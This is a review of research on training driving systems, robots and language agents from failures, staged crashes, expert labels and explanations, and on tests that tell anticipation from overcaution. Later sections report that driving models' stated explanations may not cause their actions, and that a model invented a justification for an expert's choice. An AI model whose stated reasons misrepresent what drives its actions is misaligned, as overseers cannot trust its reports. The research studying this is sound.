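People can also judge a dangerous action without anyone carrying it out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A world model generates imagined trajectories, a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a second network learns to predict the labels. The robot then plans by choosing actions whose imagined results have good predicted labels.

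The algorithm looks for trajectories on which several copies of the rating network disagree and for ones unlike any labeled so far, then asks a person to label them. It also shows the person the trajectories that the network currently rates lowest and highest. The highest-rated ones can reveal behavior that the network has rated too highly. For a driving system, they might include a quick pass at 13 m/s, which the person could mark as unsafe.

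Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In a simple navigation task, it learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the robot never entered the trap. Methods limited to user feedback on real experience produced robots that failed 75% of the time. However, the task favored ReQueST, because training began in the corner opposite the trap and the other methods rarely got near the trap. ReQueST's world model also learned from random movements, which could be dangerous for a real robot. The researchers note that safe expert demonstrations could replace these movements.

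Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used real people and mostly safe demonstrations. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena from which they could fall. Rating 700 imagined clips then took ten hours, or nearly a minute per clip, though each clip lasted less than a second. The method caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary trial and error, and the resulting agent collected an average of two of the arena's three apples. The contractors' own slips caused most of the remaining falls. Repeating the process without those recordings did not significantly change the agent's safety.

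A world model can therefore support useful warnings without being trained on any failures, at least when the danger is visible. The raters could see the edge and gave low ratings for getting close to it.

A world model trained on uneventful drives would probably never make a child appear from behind a van. A person watching an imagined pass could still call it dangerous, because they know a van can hide a child. This advantage depends on who does the rating. Novices are especially weak at predicting hidden hazards, so experienced drivers would be better raters. The rating network must also distinguish 13 m/s from 9 m/s. The main version used by Rahtz and colleagues rated one image at a time, which doesn't show speed.

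Even a correct rating leaves out the reason for it, the harm that would follow and the action that would have been better.

### Bad drivers with an expert's answers

Qu and colleagues supply two of those missing items, the harm and the better action. Their system, SAFER, released in November 2026, learns from simulated drivers whose mistakes continue until they crash. At every step, an expert policy provides the action it would have taken. The expert is a program trained by trial and error in the driving simulator CARLA.

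Most of the failures came from 13 partly trained copies of a similar driving program. The copies were saved at different stages of training, so they made different mistakes, such as braking late or running red lights. The researchers also added random noise to the controls.

They also scripted two kinds of error for the expert. In one, the car kept braking for several seconds when it should have moved off, for example after a light turned green. In the other, the car kept its throttle for 0.5 to 1 second when the expert wanted to brake, but only if the expert would still be able to stop afterward.

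| Who drove | Steps (millions) | Collisions | Average driving time per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 10.00 | 1,669 | 10 minutes |
| 13 partly trained drivers, with noise | 10.05 | 28,629 | 35 seconds |
| The expert, with noise and scripted errors | 2.00 | 268 | 12 minutes |

The 22 million steps amount to about 613 hours of driving, with 30,566 collisions, 94% of them from the partly trained drivers. The scripted errors taught recovery more than crashing, as the researchers intended. In the table, the "expert" was in a collision about every ten minutes, so it is an expert only by comparison.

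Each step in the data records what the car observed, what it did and what happened next. The expert labels each step with the action it would have taken and a *value*, its estimate of the total future reward if it took over from there.

Several networks learn from these records. A world model uses the last 1.6 seconds to predict the next 1.6 seconds for any proposed sequence of actions. A collision predictor estimates the probability that a crash will have happened by each point in that future. Another network learns to copy the expert's action labels. A planner scores 270 proposed sequences ten times a second, using their predicted reward and final value minus a penalty for collision risk.

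A planner especially needs failures in its training data because it picks the plan with the highest predicted score, and that score may be highest because of a prediction error. If 100 equally good plans had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the chosen plan would look about 2.5 points better than it was. Errors tend to be largest for actions that the data don't cover, which are the dangerous ones when the data come from careful drivers.

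Training on crash data could also lead the predictor to learn that braking causes crashes, because drivers often brake hard just before a collision. To prevent this form of causal confusion, Qu and colleagues took recorded sequences, added more braking, and penalized the predictor whenever it rated the new version as riskier than the original.

After training on the recorded data, the system practiced in the simulator for about 28 hours. It updated its predictions from its own driving, without further labels from the expert.

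### What each part of SAFER contributed

Qu and colleagues tested successive versions on 76 routes, three times each. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian, for example, halves the score.

| Version | Driving score | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Vehicles hit per 100 km | Trips that ended stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
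| Copying the expert's action labels | 0.65 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 15% |
| Planning with the world model | 0.62 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 7% |
| Adding the collision penalty | 0.70 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 5% |
| Adding practice | 0.77 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 7% |
| Adding more pedestrian data | 0.80 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 11% |

Planning alone didn't improve the score, but adding the collision penalty did, mostly because the car hit fewer pedestrians. Practice brought another significant gain, but only when it updated the reward and collision predictions along with the world model's predictions of movement. Practice didn't help in the two towns where the car had never trained. The last row's gain in driving score could be due to chance, although the improvement in the violation penalty was significant.

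Even the final version hit a pedestrian about every 18 km, so these results are better evidence of how to use failure data than of how to build a safe car.

The researchers also trained four existing methods on the same recordings, without the expert's labels. The best, DreamerV3, learns a policy inside a world model. It scored 0.82, which is not significantly different from SAFER's 0.80, and hit only 1.1 pedestrians per 100 km. The other three scored between 0.43 and 0.73.

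SAFER did better than DreamerV3 in a second simulator, MetaDrive, which replays recorded traffic. When the researchers added a vehicle meant to cause a collision, SAFER crashed in 31% of the tests and DreamerV3 in 44%. But SAFER had trained for a million steps in that simulator, while DreamerV3 had trained only on recordings. CurricuVLM, which trains on dangerous scenarios generated to suit the current policy, had the lowest crash rate at 25%.

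### What the expert's labels add

A recording of a crash shows that keeping up speed was a mistake, but it doesn't show what would have worked. In one recorded crash, a partly trained driver going 8.7 m/s accelerated toward a vehicle and hit it 1.6 seconds later. The expert's label for the moment when the driver accelerated was to brake. A policy that copies the expert's labels can learn how to recover from states that only a bad driver reaches.

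The value label corrects a different problem, in which a good action is blamed for a later mistake. Suppose a bad driver passes the van sensibly and then crashes at the next junction. The outcome makes the pass look like a mistake, but the expert's value for the same moment is higher because it assumes competent driving from then on.

The labels also make it easier to compare alternative actions. Qu and colleagues picked out the moments when the expert would have braked for a hazard. When the driver braked, the collision rate over the next 1.6 seconds was roughly half the rate when the driver didn't. A log of careful driving can't support that comparison, because the driver nearly always brakes at those moments.

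These are good reasons to collect labels, but the experiments don't show how much the labels help, because every version of SAFER trained with them. Every version also trained with the staged failures. DreamerV3's results suggest that a good method can learn a lot from the crashes alone, though DreamerV3 still depended partly on the expert, because it used part of the expert's network to process its observations.

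The labels may be less useful to a car that relies on cameras. SAFER's input is a bird's-eye view drawn from the simulator's records, which would show a child standing behind a van. Labels based on that view would recreate the earlier problem of the child's feet, where the expert reacts to a cue the learner can't see.

### Successes to copy, failures to avoid

Many collections of failures have no expert labels. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (April 2026), Wang, Cheng and colleagues proposed a way to use them. Their robot has to reach a goal in a cluttered room with a laser scanner and no map. They argue that a successful run shows actions worth copying, while a collision shows only which situations and actions to avoid.

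The method builds on an existing algorithm that trains an estimator and a policy. The estimator learns how much reward is likely to follow each action. The policy then learns to copy recorded actions, each weighted by e^A, where A is the estimator's prediction of how much better the action is than what usually happens in that situation.

This weight is never negative. An action one point better than usual gets a weight of 2.7, and one a point worse still gets 0.37. If the recordings include collisions, the policy therefore still copies the actions that led to them, but less strongly. The estimator may not even give those actions low scores, particularly early in a run that ends in a crash.

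Wang and colleagues train the estimator on both successful runs and collisions, but the policy copies only the successes. The collisions still influence the policy through the estimator's ratings. If many runs crashed after cutting close to a corner, the estimator lowers its rating of that move, and the policy gives less weight to successful runs that include it.

They trained on 200,000 recorded steps, a tenth of them from runs that ended in collision, and tested each policy in three simulated rooms.

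| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided | Collided in the hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Weighted copying, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Weighted copying, everything mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Separate roles for successes and failures | 85.3% | 10.9% | 25.3% |

Mixing the failures in with the demonstrations did worse than leaving them out, as expected from the argument. But the differences are small. Giving failures and demonstrations separate roles in training led to 49 collisions in 450 runs, compared with 59 for behavior cloning, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

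The comparison with simple mixing also changes two things at once. In the version with separate roles, collisions made up 10% of the data but 1.5% of the estimator's training samples. The researchers chose the low share to keep the robot from becoming too cautious. Some of the benefit may come from this low share rather than from keeping collisions out of the policy's examples.

In real rooms, the robot trained with separate roles reached its goals without a collision, while the other versions crashed or got stuck. A four-legged robot using the same policy also avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. These demonstrations are encouraging, but they are too few to estimate a collision rate, and the one with the pedestrian tested how the robot reacts to a person who has already appeared.

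### Dangers that nobody staged

A simulator contains only the dangers its designers put in. Partly trained drivers reduce this problem for driving errors, because they make mistakes that nobody has to script. Designers still have to add hazards, such as children in the street, because a driver's mistakes won't create them.

Counting failures by type can reveal some of the gaps in the training data. Of the 21,287 recorded collisions that Qu and colleagues examined, only 2,896 involved a pedestrian. Their predictor was also worse at timing those collisions than collisions with vehicles. So they added the extra pedestrian data described above, 6.5 million more steps of driving that included scenes in which pedestrians stepped into the car's path.

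Counts like these show which known hazards are underrepresented, but they can't reveal a kind of hazard that is missing altogether. The interviews and the search for unexplained slowing described earlier could help identify those missing hazards.

### Errors that don't look real

Staged mistakes may also differ from those a trained system makes. A driver that crashes every 35 seconds probably fails in cruder ways than one nearly ready for the road.

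SAFER's collision predictor worked well on crashes from its training data but gave almost no warning of the crashes that the final system had. On the recorded crashes, it gave a probability above 50% in at least 95% of cases one second before impact, with no false alarms in 4,500 checks of safe driving. The final system then had 68 collisions while moving, and its predictor gave a probability above 50% for only about 5% of these at any time in the last 1.6 seconds. Some drop is inevitable, because the planner avoids the crashes that the predictor correctly predicts.

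Simulated traffic can also be unrealistic. In MetaDrive, the recorded vehicles don't react to the car being tested, so one may hit it from behind when it slows down. For practice in MetaDrive, Qu and colleagues therefore dropped their rule that braking must not raise the predicted risk. A system that learned from those collisions could become less likely to brake on a real road, where the driver behind would usually brake too.

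Staged data can be useful even when they are imperfect. SAFE-GIL used simplified equations for its drone that ignored delays in the controls. On one course, the drone crashed in 40% of tests with a safety filter that relied on these equations during flight, but had no crashes with a policy trained using disturbances from the same equations. Errors in a simulation may do less damage when they affect only which situations the expert practices, since the expert still makes the corrections on the real machine.

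### Copying the mistake, or braking for everything

The simplest way to keep a policy from copying a mistake is never to use the mistake as a training target. SAFE-GIL stores the expert's command instead of the disturbed one, and SAFER trains its copying network on the expert's labels. Where no expert is available, the policy can be trained to copy only successes, as in the navigation study. Giving bad examples less weight is a weaker protection, and it wasn't enough for ChauffeurNet, which kept hitting parked cars until the researchers also switched off copying for half of the examples.

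Excessive caution is harder to avoid. After training on the extra pedestrian data, SAFER got stuck on 11% of its trips, up from 7%, and completed slightly less of each route. It may have learned to wait for pedestrians who were not going to cross.

One cause is that staged data make dangers look common. If engineers simulated a child behind the parked van in half of all passes, when the true rate is one in 10,000, a predictor trained on those passes would greatly overestimate the risk. SAFER adds to this effect by giving collisions 20 times the normal weight when training its predictor. With that weight, an otherwise perfect predictor would output about 17% when the true risk is 1%.

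Engineers can correct the predictor by weighting each pass according to how often it happens on real roads. With this correction, the car should still slow down. If passing at 13 m/s saves one second and hits a child once in 10,000 passes, it saves 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, for each child injured, which hardly anyone would accept. The correction matters more when a van is parked against a wall, because the true risk there is close to zero and slowing down achieves nothing.

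The training data therefore need to include harmless scenes that look much like the dangerous ones. Examples are Luo and colleagues' scenes without a pedestrian, and scenes in which the expert drives at normal speed past a van that could not hide anyone.

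## Do recorded reasons and alternative actions improve trained agents?

A language agent can often see the result of a bad action by trying it, such as by clicking the wrong button and reading the page that loads, whereas a driving system needs a simulator. Agents that train on such attempts complete more tasks than agents that only copy experts. Training on a *rationale*, a written reason attached to an action, can also help, but in the main experiment it helped only when the writer had seen the results of the other actions. Nearly all of this evidence is about task success rather than avoided harm. Some driving systems now produce reasons too, but it is doubtful how much those reasons determine what the car does.

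### Trying what the expert didn't do

Zhang and colleagues, whose flight-booking example appeared earlier, return the agent to each situation in the expert records and have it propose several alternative actions. The software carries out each action and saves what appears next, such as an error message or a new page, but nobody scores the results.

They tested two ways of learning from these attempts. In *implicit world modeling*, the agent learns to predict what each action leads to:

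L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an action tried in it and s′ is the text that appeared next. This is the behavior cloning loss with the action's result as the target instead of the expert's choice. The same network then trains on the expert's actions as usual. The predictions help only by teaching the network about consequences before it learns to copy, because the network, unlike SAFER's planner, doesn't compare plans while it works.

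In *self-reflection*, the language model reads the expert's action, the alternatives and the result of each, then explains why the expert's action was better. The agent learns to write this explanation and then the expert's action. For example, if a shopper has $20 to spend and the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt, the explanation for rejecting a $30 red shirt is that it costs too much.

Some of these lessons would be hard to learn without trying alternative actions. In a simulated customer service task, the expert looked up a customer with a function called "find_user_id_by_name_zip". The agent's alternatives all used "find_user_id_by_name_and_zip", and the system replied that no such action existed. Because the expert used the correct name, the expert's record doesn't show that the other one fails.

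The researchers trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Both methods beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. The table gives success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop, a simulated online store, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
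| Copying the expert | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Predicting results, then copying | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| Explanations written after seeing results | 58.2% | 85.2% |
| Explanations written without seeing alternatives or results | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Preferring the expert's action to the alternatives | 53.1% | 82.8% |

The alternatives partly made up for having fewer demonstrations. On WebShop, training on an eighth of the expert records plus the agent's own attempts beat imitation with all the records. Longer training doesn't explain the benefit of predicting results, because the researchers kept the number of updates the same. They are less clear about whether adding explanations meant more updates. They say every method had the same step budget, but their appendix describes the same number of passes over the data, and explanations make each pass longer.

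Ordinary trial and error helped even more in environments that can score success automatically. On WebShop, it raised the imitation-trained model from 47.3% to 80.5%. Models that had first learned from alternative actions still did better after trial and error, reaching 91.4% with predictions and 89.8% with explanations.

### Reasons written without seeing the outcome

Explanations written without information about the alternative actions cut the WebShop score almost in half. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to invented facts, since the model had to justify the expert's click without knowing what any other click would do. That is plausible, but the better explanations mention both the alternatives and their results, so the experiment can't show whether listing the alternatives alone would have been enough. The researchers also drew the better WebShop explanations only from shorter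 shopping sessions.

The last row of the table shows results for *direct preference optimization*, which makes the expert's action more likely relative to an alternative without giving a reason. Training collapsed within tens of steps on both benchmarks, and the scores come from the best version saved before the collapse.

Training on preferences can also teach an agent something false, because an alternative action isn't necessarily bad. For example, two different clicks may lead to the same purchase. The researchers found that explanations worked best with two to four alternatives per situation, partly because larger sets sometimes included actions that would also have succeeded.

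Even an explanation based on real results can include a made-up reason. In one WebShop example, the shopper wants blue wireless headphones for under $130, and the expert chooses a color option called "non-ears blue". The model's explanation rejects "blue with ears" because it may not be the style the shopper wants, although the shopper never mentioned ears. The instructions had told the model to justify the expert's choice, and it did, much like the people who explained their choice between identical stockings.

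### What success rates leave out

An agent that buys the wrong headphones lowers WebShop's success rate as much as one that gives up. The other benchmarks also measure whether the agent finishes the task or finds the right answer. None of these benchmarks measures the harm an agent does when it fails.

Part of BFCLv3, a benchmark in which agents call software functions, comes closest to testing caution. In some tasks, the function needed for the request is missing at first. In others, the user has left out necessary information, and the agent should ask for it instead of guessing.

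| Success rate | Before training | Copying | Predicting results | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing function, Llama 3B | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Missing function, Qwen 7B | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Missing function, Llama 8B | 8.0% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Missing information, Llama 3B | 1.3% | 6.7% | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| Missing information, Qwen 7B | 12.0% | 9.3% | 14.7% | 10.0% |
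| Missing information, Llama 8B | 4.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Predicting results never did worse than copying, but training on explanations did worse in three of the six rows. Most of the scores are multiples of 1.3 points, which suggests about 75 tasks per row, so many of the differences amount to a few tasks. Still, the explanations probably did poorly because the researchers trained only on tasks where the agent had everything it needed. Every explanation therefore gave reasons for going ahead, and the agent never saw a case where it should stop and ask.

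Collecting the alternatives can be harmful too. In WebShop, the software also tried "buy now" at a step where the expert was still choosing a color. This is harmless in a simulated store, but on a real website it would place an order.

The method also records only what happens immediately after each action. The page after "buy now" shows the same thank-you message whether or not the headphones are the right ones. Likewise, if a car passes the parked van once at 13 m/s and nothing happens, an explanation based on that pass would give no reason to prefer 9 m/s.

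### Copying a search or only its answer

An expert who compares options before deciding carries out a search, which can be recorded along with the decision. In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues tested whether training on such records helps. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One network learned only from correct solutions. Another learned from written records of a program's whole search, including wrong turns and backtracking, even though many of the searches never found an answer. The network trained on searches solved about 51% of new puzzles, compared with about 26% for the network trained on correct solutions.

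The second network did better partly because it could try many combinations before it finished, while the first had learned to answer in one go. Searching this way works in a puzzle because a wrong attempt does no harm and can be detected with arithmetic. A driver can do it only by imagining the options, and needs good predictions to recognize a bad one.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish, a powerful chess program, to label positions from 10 million games. A network trained to score every legal move played better than one trained only to copy Stockfish's choice.

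The two networks had different amounts of data, however, because the same games supplied about 15.3 billion scored moves but only about 530 million best moves, or roughly 29 labels per position instead of one. When the researchers trained on equal amounts, the results largely supported the idea that the extra data explained the advantage. Labeling alternatives may therefore help mainly by providing more labels for each recorded situation. That would still be valuable for dangerous situations, which are scarce, but it requires a judge as reliable as Stockfish, and none exists for driving.

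More recently, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, tried to turn whole attempts into general advice. They had one language model read another's attempts and write instructions for that model's future tasks. To train the instruction writer, they had the other model retry the old tasks with the new instructions, and rewarded the writer when the results improved. On most types of task not used in training, the trained writer did better than an untrained one.

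Shalev and colleagues motivate their work with mistakes that rule out a second attempt, such as ruining the only ingredients for a meal. At test time, the agent gets one chance at each task, but training depends on replaying tasks, so training for dangerous work would need a simulator.

### Failed attempts as examples

Developers training language agents have often thrown away failed attempts. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues kept them, and the agents improved over repeated rounds by learning from failures during their own exploration.

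Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Failure*, used a simpler method. They had GPT-3.5 attempt math problems with a calculator, and added a sentence to each problem asking for a correct solution if the attempt had succeeded or an incorrect one if it had failed. They then trained a smaller model on all the attempts, and always asked it for a correct solution when they tested it.

The table gives average accuracy on four sets of math problems. The second and third columns of scores include 10,000 failed attempts.

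| Model and number of successful attempts | Successes only | Failures added without labels | Failures added with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,000 | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| 7B, 5,000 | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| 13B, 2,000 | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| 13B, 5,000 | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

Most of the large gain in the first row came from adding the failures rather than labeling them. Every model made two passes over its data, so the models with failures in that row also trained six times as long, and it is hard to say how much the failures themselves contributed.

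The models don't seem to have learned what a mistake is. The labels helped them distinguish two kinds of example, but the meaning of the labels made no clear difference. The original labels gave 63.6%, swapped labels, with successes marked "incorrectly", gave 63.3%, and random strings gave 64.0%.

As the number of failures grew, the model got better at predicting successful solutions, which suggests that it was learning mainly from the correct parts of failed attempts rather than learning what to avoid. It also picked up errors. On one problem set, 3.6% of calculator calls were faulty after training on successes only, compared with 10.5% after adding unlabeled failures and 7.9% after adding labeled ones, even though accuracy improved. A faulty calculator call does no damage, but an agent that moves money or drives a car could do harm by copying errors from failed attempts.

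The quality of the failures mattered a lot. Failures from a weaker model lowered the score in the first row to 52.7%, below the score from training on successes alone. Staging failures with crude, partly trained agents could therefore make a learner worse, at least if it copies their actions.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *NAT*, a version published a year later, that the method beats ordinary fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and a common form of reinforcement learning. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) has since extended the idea to experts' failed attempts, and *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) has extended it to faulty reasoning.

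*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) comes closer to teaching a model what to avoid. During one critical phase of training, each extra wrong answer improved accuracy ten times as much as an extra right one. The paper emphasizes near misses, answers that are plausible but wrong. A driving example might be passing the van at 11 m/s, which looks careful but is too fast to stop for the child.

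Showing a model its mistake can also backfire. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave six small language models a record of a tool call that had just failed. Their probability of repeating the call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. The models received the failure as input rather than being trained on it, and the largest had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to training or to larger models. It does suggest describing a rejected action instead of quoting it.

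### Driving systems that give reasons

Wayve, a British self-driving company, trained its LINGO-1 model on commentary from expert drivers, who explained what they were doing and why as they drove around the UK. Commenting live may have slowed the drivers' reactions, as it did in the hazard tests. LINGO-1, announced in September 2023, could comment on a drive and answer questions about it. Wayve put its accuracy at about 60% of human level. The model didn't control a car, so its results can't show whether commentary makes a system drive more safely. LINGO-2, announced in April 2024, both drove and commented.

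NVIDIA trained the driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) on 700,000 video segments with short explanations, called *chains of causation*, that were added afterward. To write one, a person watches the two seconds before a decision and lists whatever might have influenced it. The person then watches the next six seconds, identifies what the driver did and explains it using only items from the list. People checked or wrote about a tenth of the explanations, and language models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest in a similar way.

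The two stages guard well against hindsight, because a child who appears in the fourth second can't be given as the reason for braking two seconds earlier. But nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, so the explanations are an observer's best guess.

The labeling rules may also leave out the most important reason to slow down at the parked van, which is that someone could be hidden. Labelers choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, where the speed options include following another vehicle, yielding to a road user and adapting to road features such as curves and bumps. None of these clearly covers slowing down for someone who might be hidden. The closest may be adapting to the road, and a labeler who chose it might give the narrow gap as the reason. The rules also discourage vague advice to be cautious, which is sensible in general but could keep labelers from mentioning a child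 who might not be there.

NVIDIA compared models trained on the same clips with and without explanations. Each model proposed six paths, and the researchers measured how far the closest one was from the path the human took. On difficult scenes, the average distance was 0.87 m with explanations and 0.99 m without. This is fairly good evidence that explanations help a model predict human driving, but the closest of six paths may not be the one the car would follow.

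The evidence on safety is weaker. In 75 simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11%, down from 17%. It had close encounters with other road users in 3%, down from 4%, a difference of about one scene. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 km to 0.50 km. When NVIDIA left out close encounters that weren't the car's fault, the distance barely changed, from 0.86 km to 0.87 km.

Writing the explanation took about 70 milliseconds, during which a car going 13 m/s travels 0.9 m. This delay is small enough to accept if the explanation improves the decision.

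NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to improve the explanations. A language model graded them from 0 to 5, and a program checked whether the behavior they described matched the planned path.

| Training | Explanation grade | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying paths and explanations | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Rewarding good explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
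| Also rewarding a match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Also penalizing unsafe paths | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only good explanations, the explanations matched the car's plans less often. Rewarding a match fixed this, as expected, since the reward and the test used the same measure. Close encounters dropped most when NVIDIA penalized unsafe paths directly.

By August 2026, the family also included Alpamayo 1.5 Nano and the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. NVIDIA reports simulation scores of 1.50 ± 0.13 for Super and 1.37 ± 0.10 for Nano on 913 scenes. The ranges overlap, and neither model was compared with a version without explanations.

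Alpamayo 2 Super can also write explanations for other systems' training data. By default, it bases them on the path the driver went on to take. If a recording lacks that path, the model can predict one and base the explanation on that. The explanation then describes what the model would have done, though it may read like a driver's reason.

### Does the stated reason control the car?

The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a driving model's explanation can be coherent but have no causal link to its decision. This is possible even when the model drives well and its explanation scores highly for matching its path, because the model could choose the path first and then describe it accurately.

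The design of Alpamayo-R1 allows for either possibility. Its path planner receives the explanation along with the camera images and the car's recent motion. If the images and motion already predict the driver's path well, training does little to make the planner use the explanation.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation affects its planned path by changing only the explanation. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical whenever the model could see the road or its own recent motion. The explanation had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5 in any version of the test. It slightly influenced a second model, OpenREAD, but only when that model couldn't see the road.

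Another benchmark, VLADriveBench, reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), it found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does affect its actions, while the reasoning of another model, ORION, has no effect. VLADriveBench tested the models in the CARLA simulator and used a different method to change their explanations, which might account for the conflict. A model could, for example, ignore an instruction to accelerate into a visible obstacle but still respond to a more plausible change. For now, it would be unwise to assume that a model's explanation determines its actions.

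A model can also fail to respond to the hazard itself. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier findings that some planners barely change their path when the camera images are badly corrupted, but respond strongly to changes in the car's measured speed. This resembles the brake light problem. The findings don't show whether the planners fail to detect a hazard or detect it without acting.

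*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) combines the two kinds of test. It measures how changes to the explanation affect the path, and separately removes the object the explanation mentions and lets the model reason again. In the van example, researchers could change "slowing for the van" to "the road is clear", then undo that change and erase the van from the images. If the car slowed just as much both times, neither the words nor the van was making it slow.

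Training on explanations could still help even if the explanations a car writes while driving don't affect what it does. Learning to write that a van may hide a child could teach the network to pay attention to vans, and the planner might use what the network learned without using the sentence. That would reconcile NVIDIA's better path predictions with the results of *CausalDriveBench*, but it would mean engineers can't make the car more careful by correcting what it writes.

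*Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking the explanation against the planned path while the car is driving. This check could catch a plan to continue at 13 m/s when the explanation mentions the van. It would miss the same plan if the explanation were that the road is clear, because the two would agree.

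## How can a test tell anticipation from reaction?

Engineers can't rely on a driving system's stated reasons to show what it foresees, so they have to watch what it does. Accident counts usually don't distinguish a careful system from a careless one, because most latent hazards never develop. A better test records whether the system changes its behavior before a danger is visible, and whether it drives normally when caution is unnecessary.

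### Why counting accidents isn't enough

Suppose two policies each pass 1,000 parked vans, one at 9 m/s and the other at 13 m/s. At the earlier rate of one child per 10,000 passes, the faster policy will probably never encounter a child. Both policies then have perfect records, and the faster one has saved about 17 minutes. A benchmark that rewards progress would rank the faster policy first.

Even a test run in which a child appears may not distinguish anticipation from reaction. If the child appears 20 m ahead, the faster car can also stop in time, because it needs only 18.6 m.

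Engineers could put a child behind every van in a simulator. This would quickly expose the faster policy, but a policy that drove very slowly past everything would get a perfect score.

### A test with a van and a trailer

A test can use two versions of a simulated street. One has a parked van that could hide a child. The other has a trailer of the same width in the same place, but too low to hide anyone. The car approaches both at 13 m/s. In some runs with the van, a child steps out when the car is between 12 and 20 m away. Nobody steps out in the other van runs or in any of the trailer runs.

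The main measurement is the car's speed 20 m before the van or trailer, where no part of the child is visible. The figures below are invented, but the collisions follow from the reaction time and braking assumed throughout, with the child equally likely to appear at any distance in that range.

| Policy | Collisions in 1,000 ordinary passes | Collisions in 100 passes with a child | Speed approaching the van | Speed approaching the trailer |
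|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0 | 83 | 13 m/s | 13 m/s |
| Anticipating | 0 | 0 | 9 m/s | 13 m/s |
| Overcautious | 0 | 0 | 9 m/s | 9 m/s |

Ordinary passes don't distinguish the policies at all. Passes with a child expose the reactive policy, but only the trailer exposes the overcautious one.

This test also needs far fewer runs than counting accidents, because every run produces a speed whether or not a child appears. If the difference in speed between the van and the trailer had a standard deviation of 2 m/s across pairs, 20 pairs would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 1 m/s.

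The child still has to appear in some runs, because a car can slow down and still be going too fast. A policy that passes at 11 m/s, for example, has shown some anticipation but not enough. The runs with a child also help check the simulator. Until the child is visible, the car should drive exactly as it does when nobody is there. If it slows more before then, something has revealed the child early, such as a shadow or a bird's-eye view like the one SAFER uses.

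A policy can also be too cautious at the van. The car can stop for a child 12 m ahead at any speed up to about 9.9 m/s. A policy that passes at 3 m/s is no safer by this test, but it takes ten seconds to cover 30 m instead of about three. Testers should therefore record the time lost at both the van and the trailer. They should also record how hard the car brakes, since braking suddenly for a harmless trailer could cause a rear-end collision.

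Testing a policy in other scenes can narrow down why it slows. An open road would show whether the narrow gap matters, and a hedge or a stopped bus would show whether the policy has learned about hidden people or only about vans.

### Paired scenes for driving models

Luo and colleagues come close to this design with street scenes that have two versions, one in which a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle and one with no pedestrian. They score slowing before the pedestrian is visible separately from extra braking afterward, and they also count unnecessary braking when there is no pedestrian.

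The researchers retrained two driving models over five rounds, generating more scenes of the kinds each model still failed. On 200 pairs of test scenes built from streets kept out of training, the collision-free rate rose from 0.261 to 0.579 for one model and from 0.390 to 0.765 for the other. The rate of unnecessary braking never exceeded 0.013.

The model trained without the pedestrian-free scenes had a collision-free rate of 0.944, but only because it braked indiscriminately. A test that counted only collisions would have ranked that version first. During development, Luo and colleagues therefore reject any version with an unnecessary braking rate above 0.10, then choose the remaining version with the fewest collisions.

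The separate scores also showed that both models had learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle but still braked too little once the pedestrian appeared. Anticipation can therefore improve without reaction improving much. In a real car, one of the retrained models passed safely in four of five attempts, up from one of five before retraining. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference.

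Both versions in each pair contain a vehicle that could hide someone, so a model that slowed for every parked vehicle could pass. Adding the low trailer, which could hide nobody, would expose such a model.

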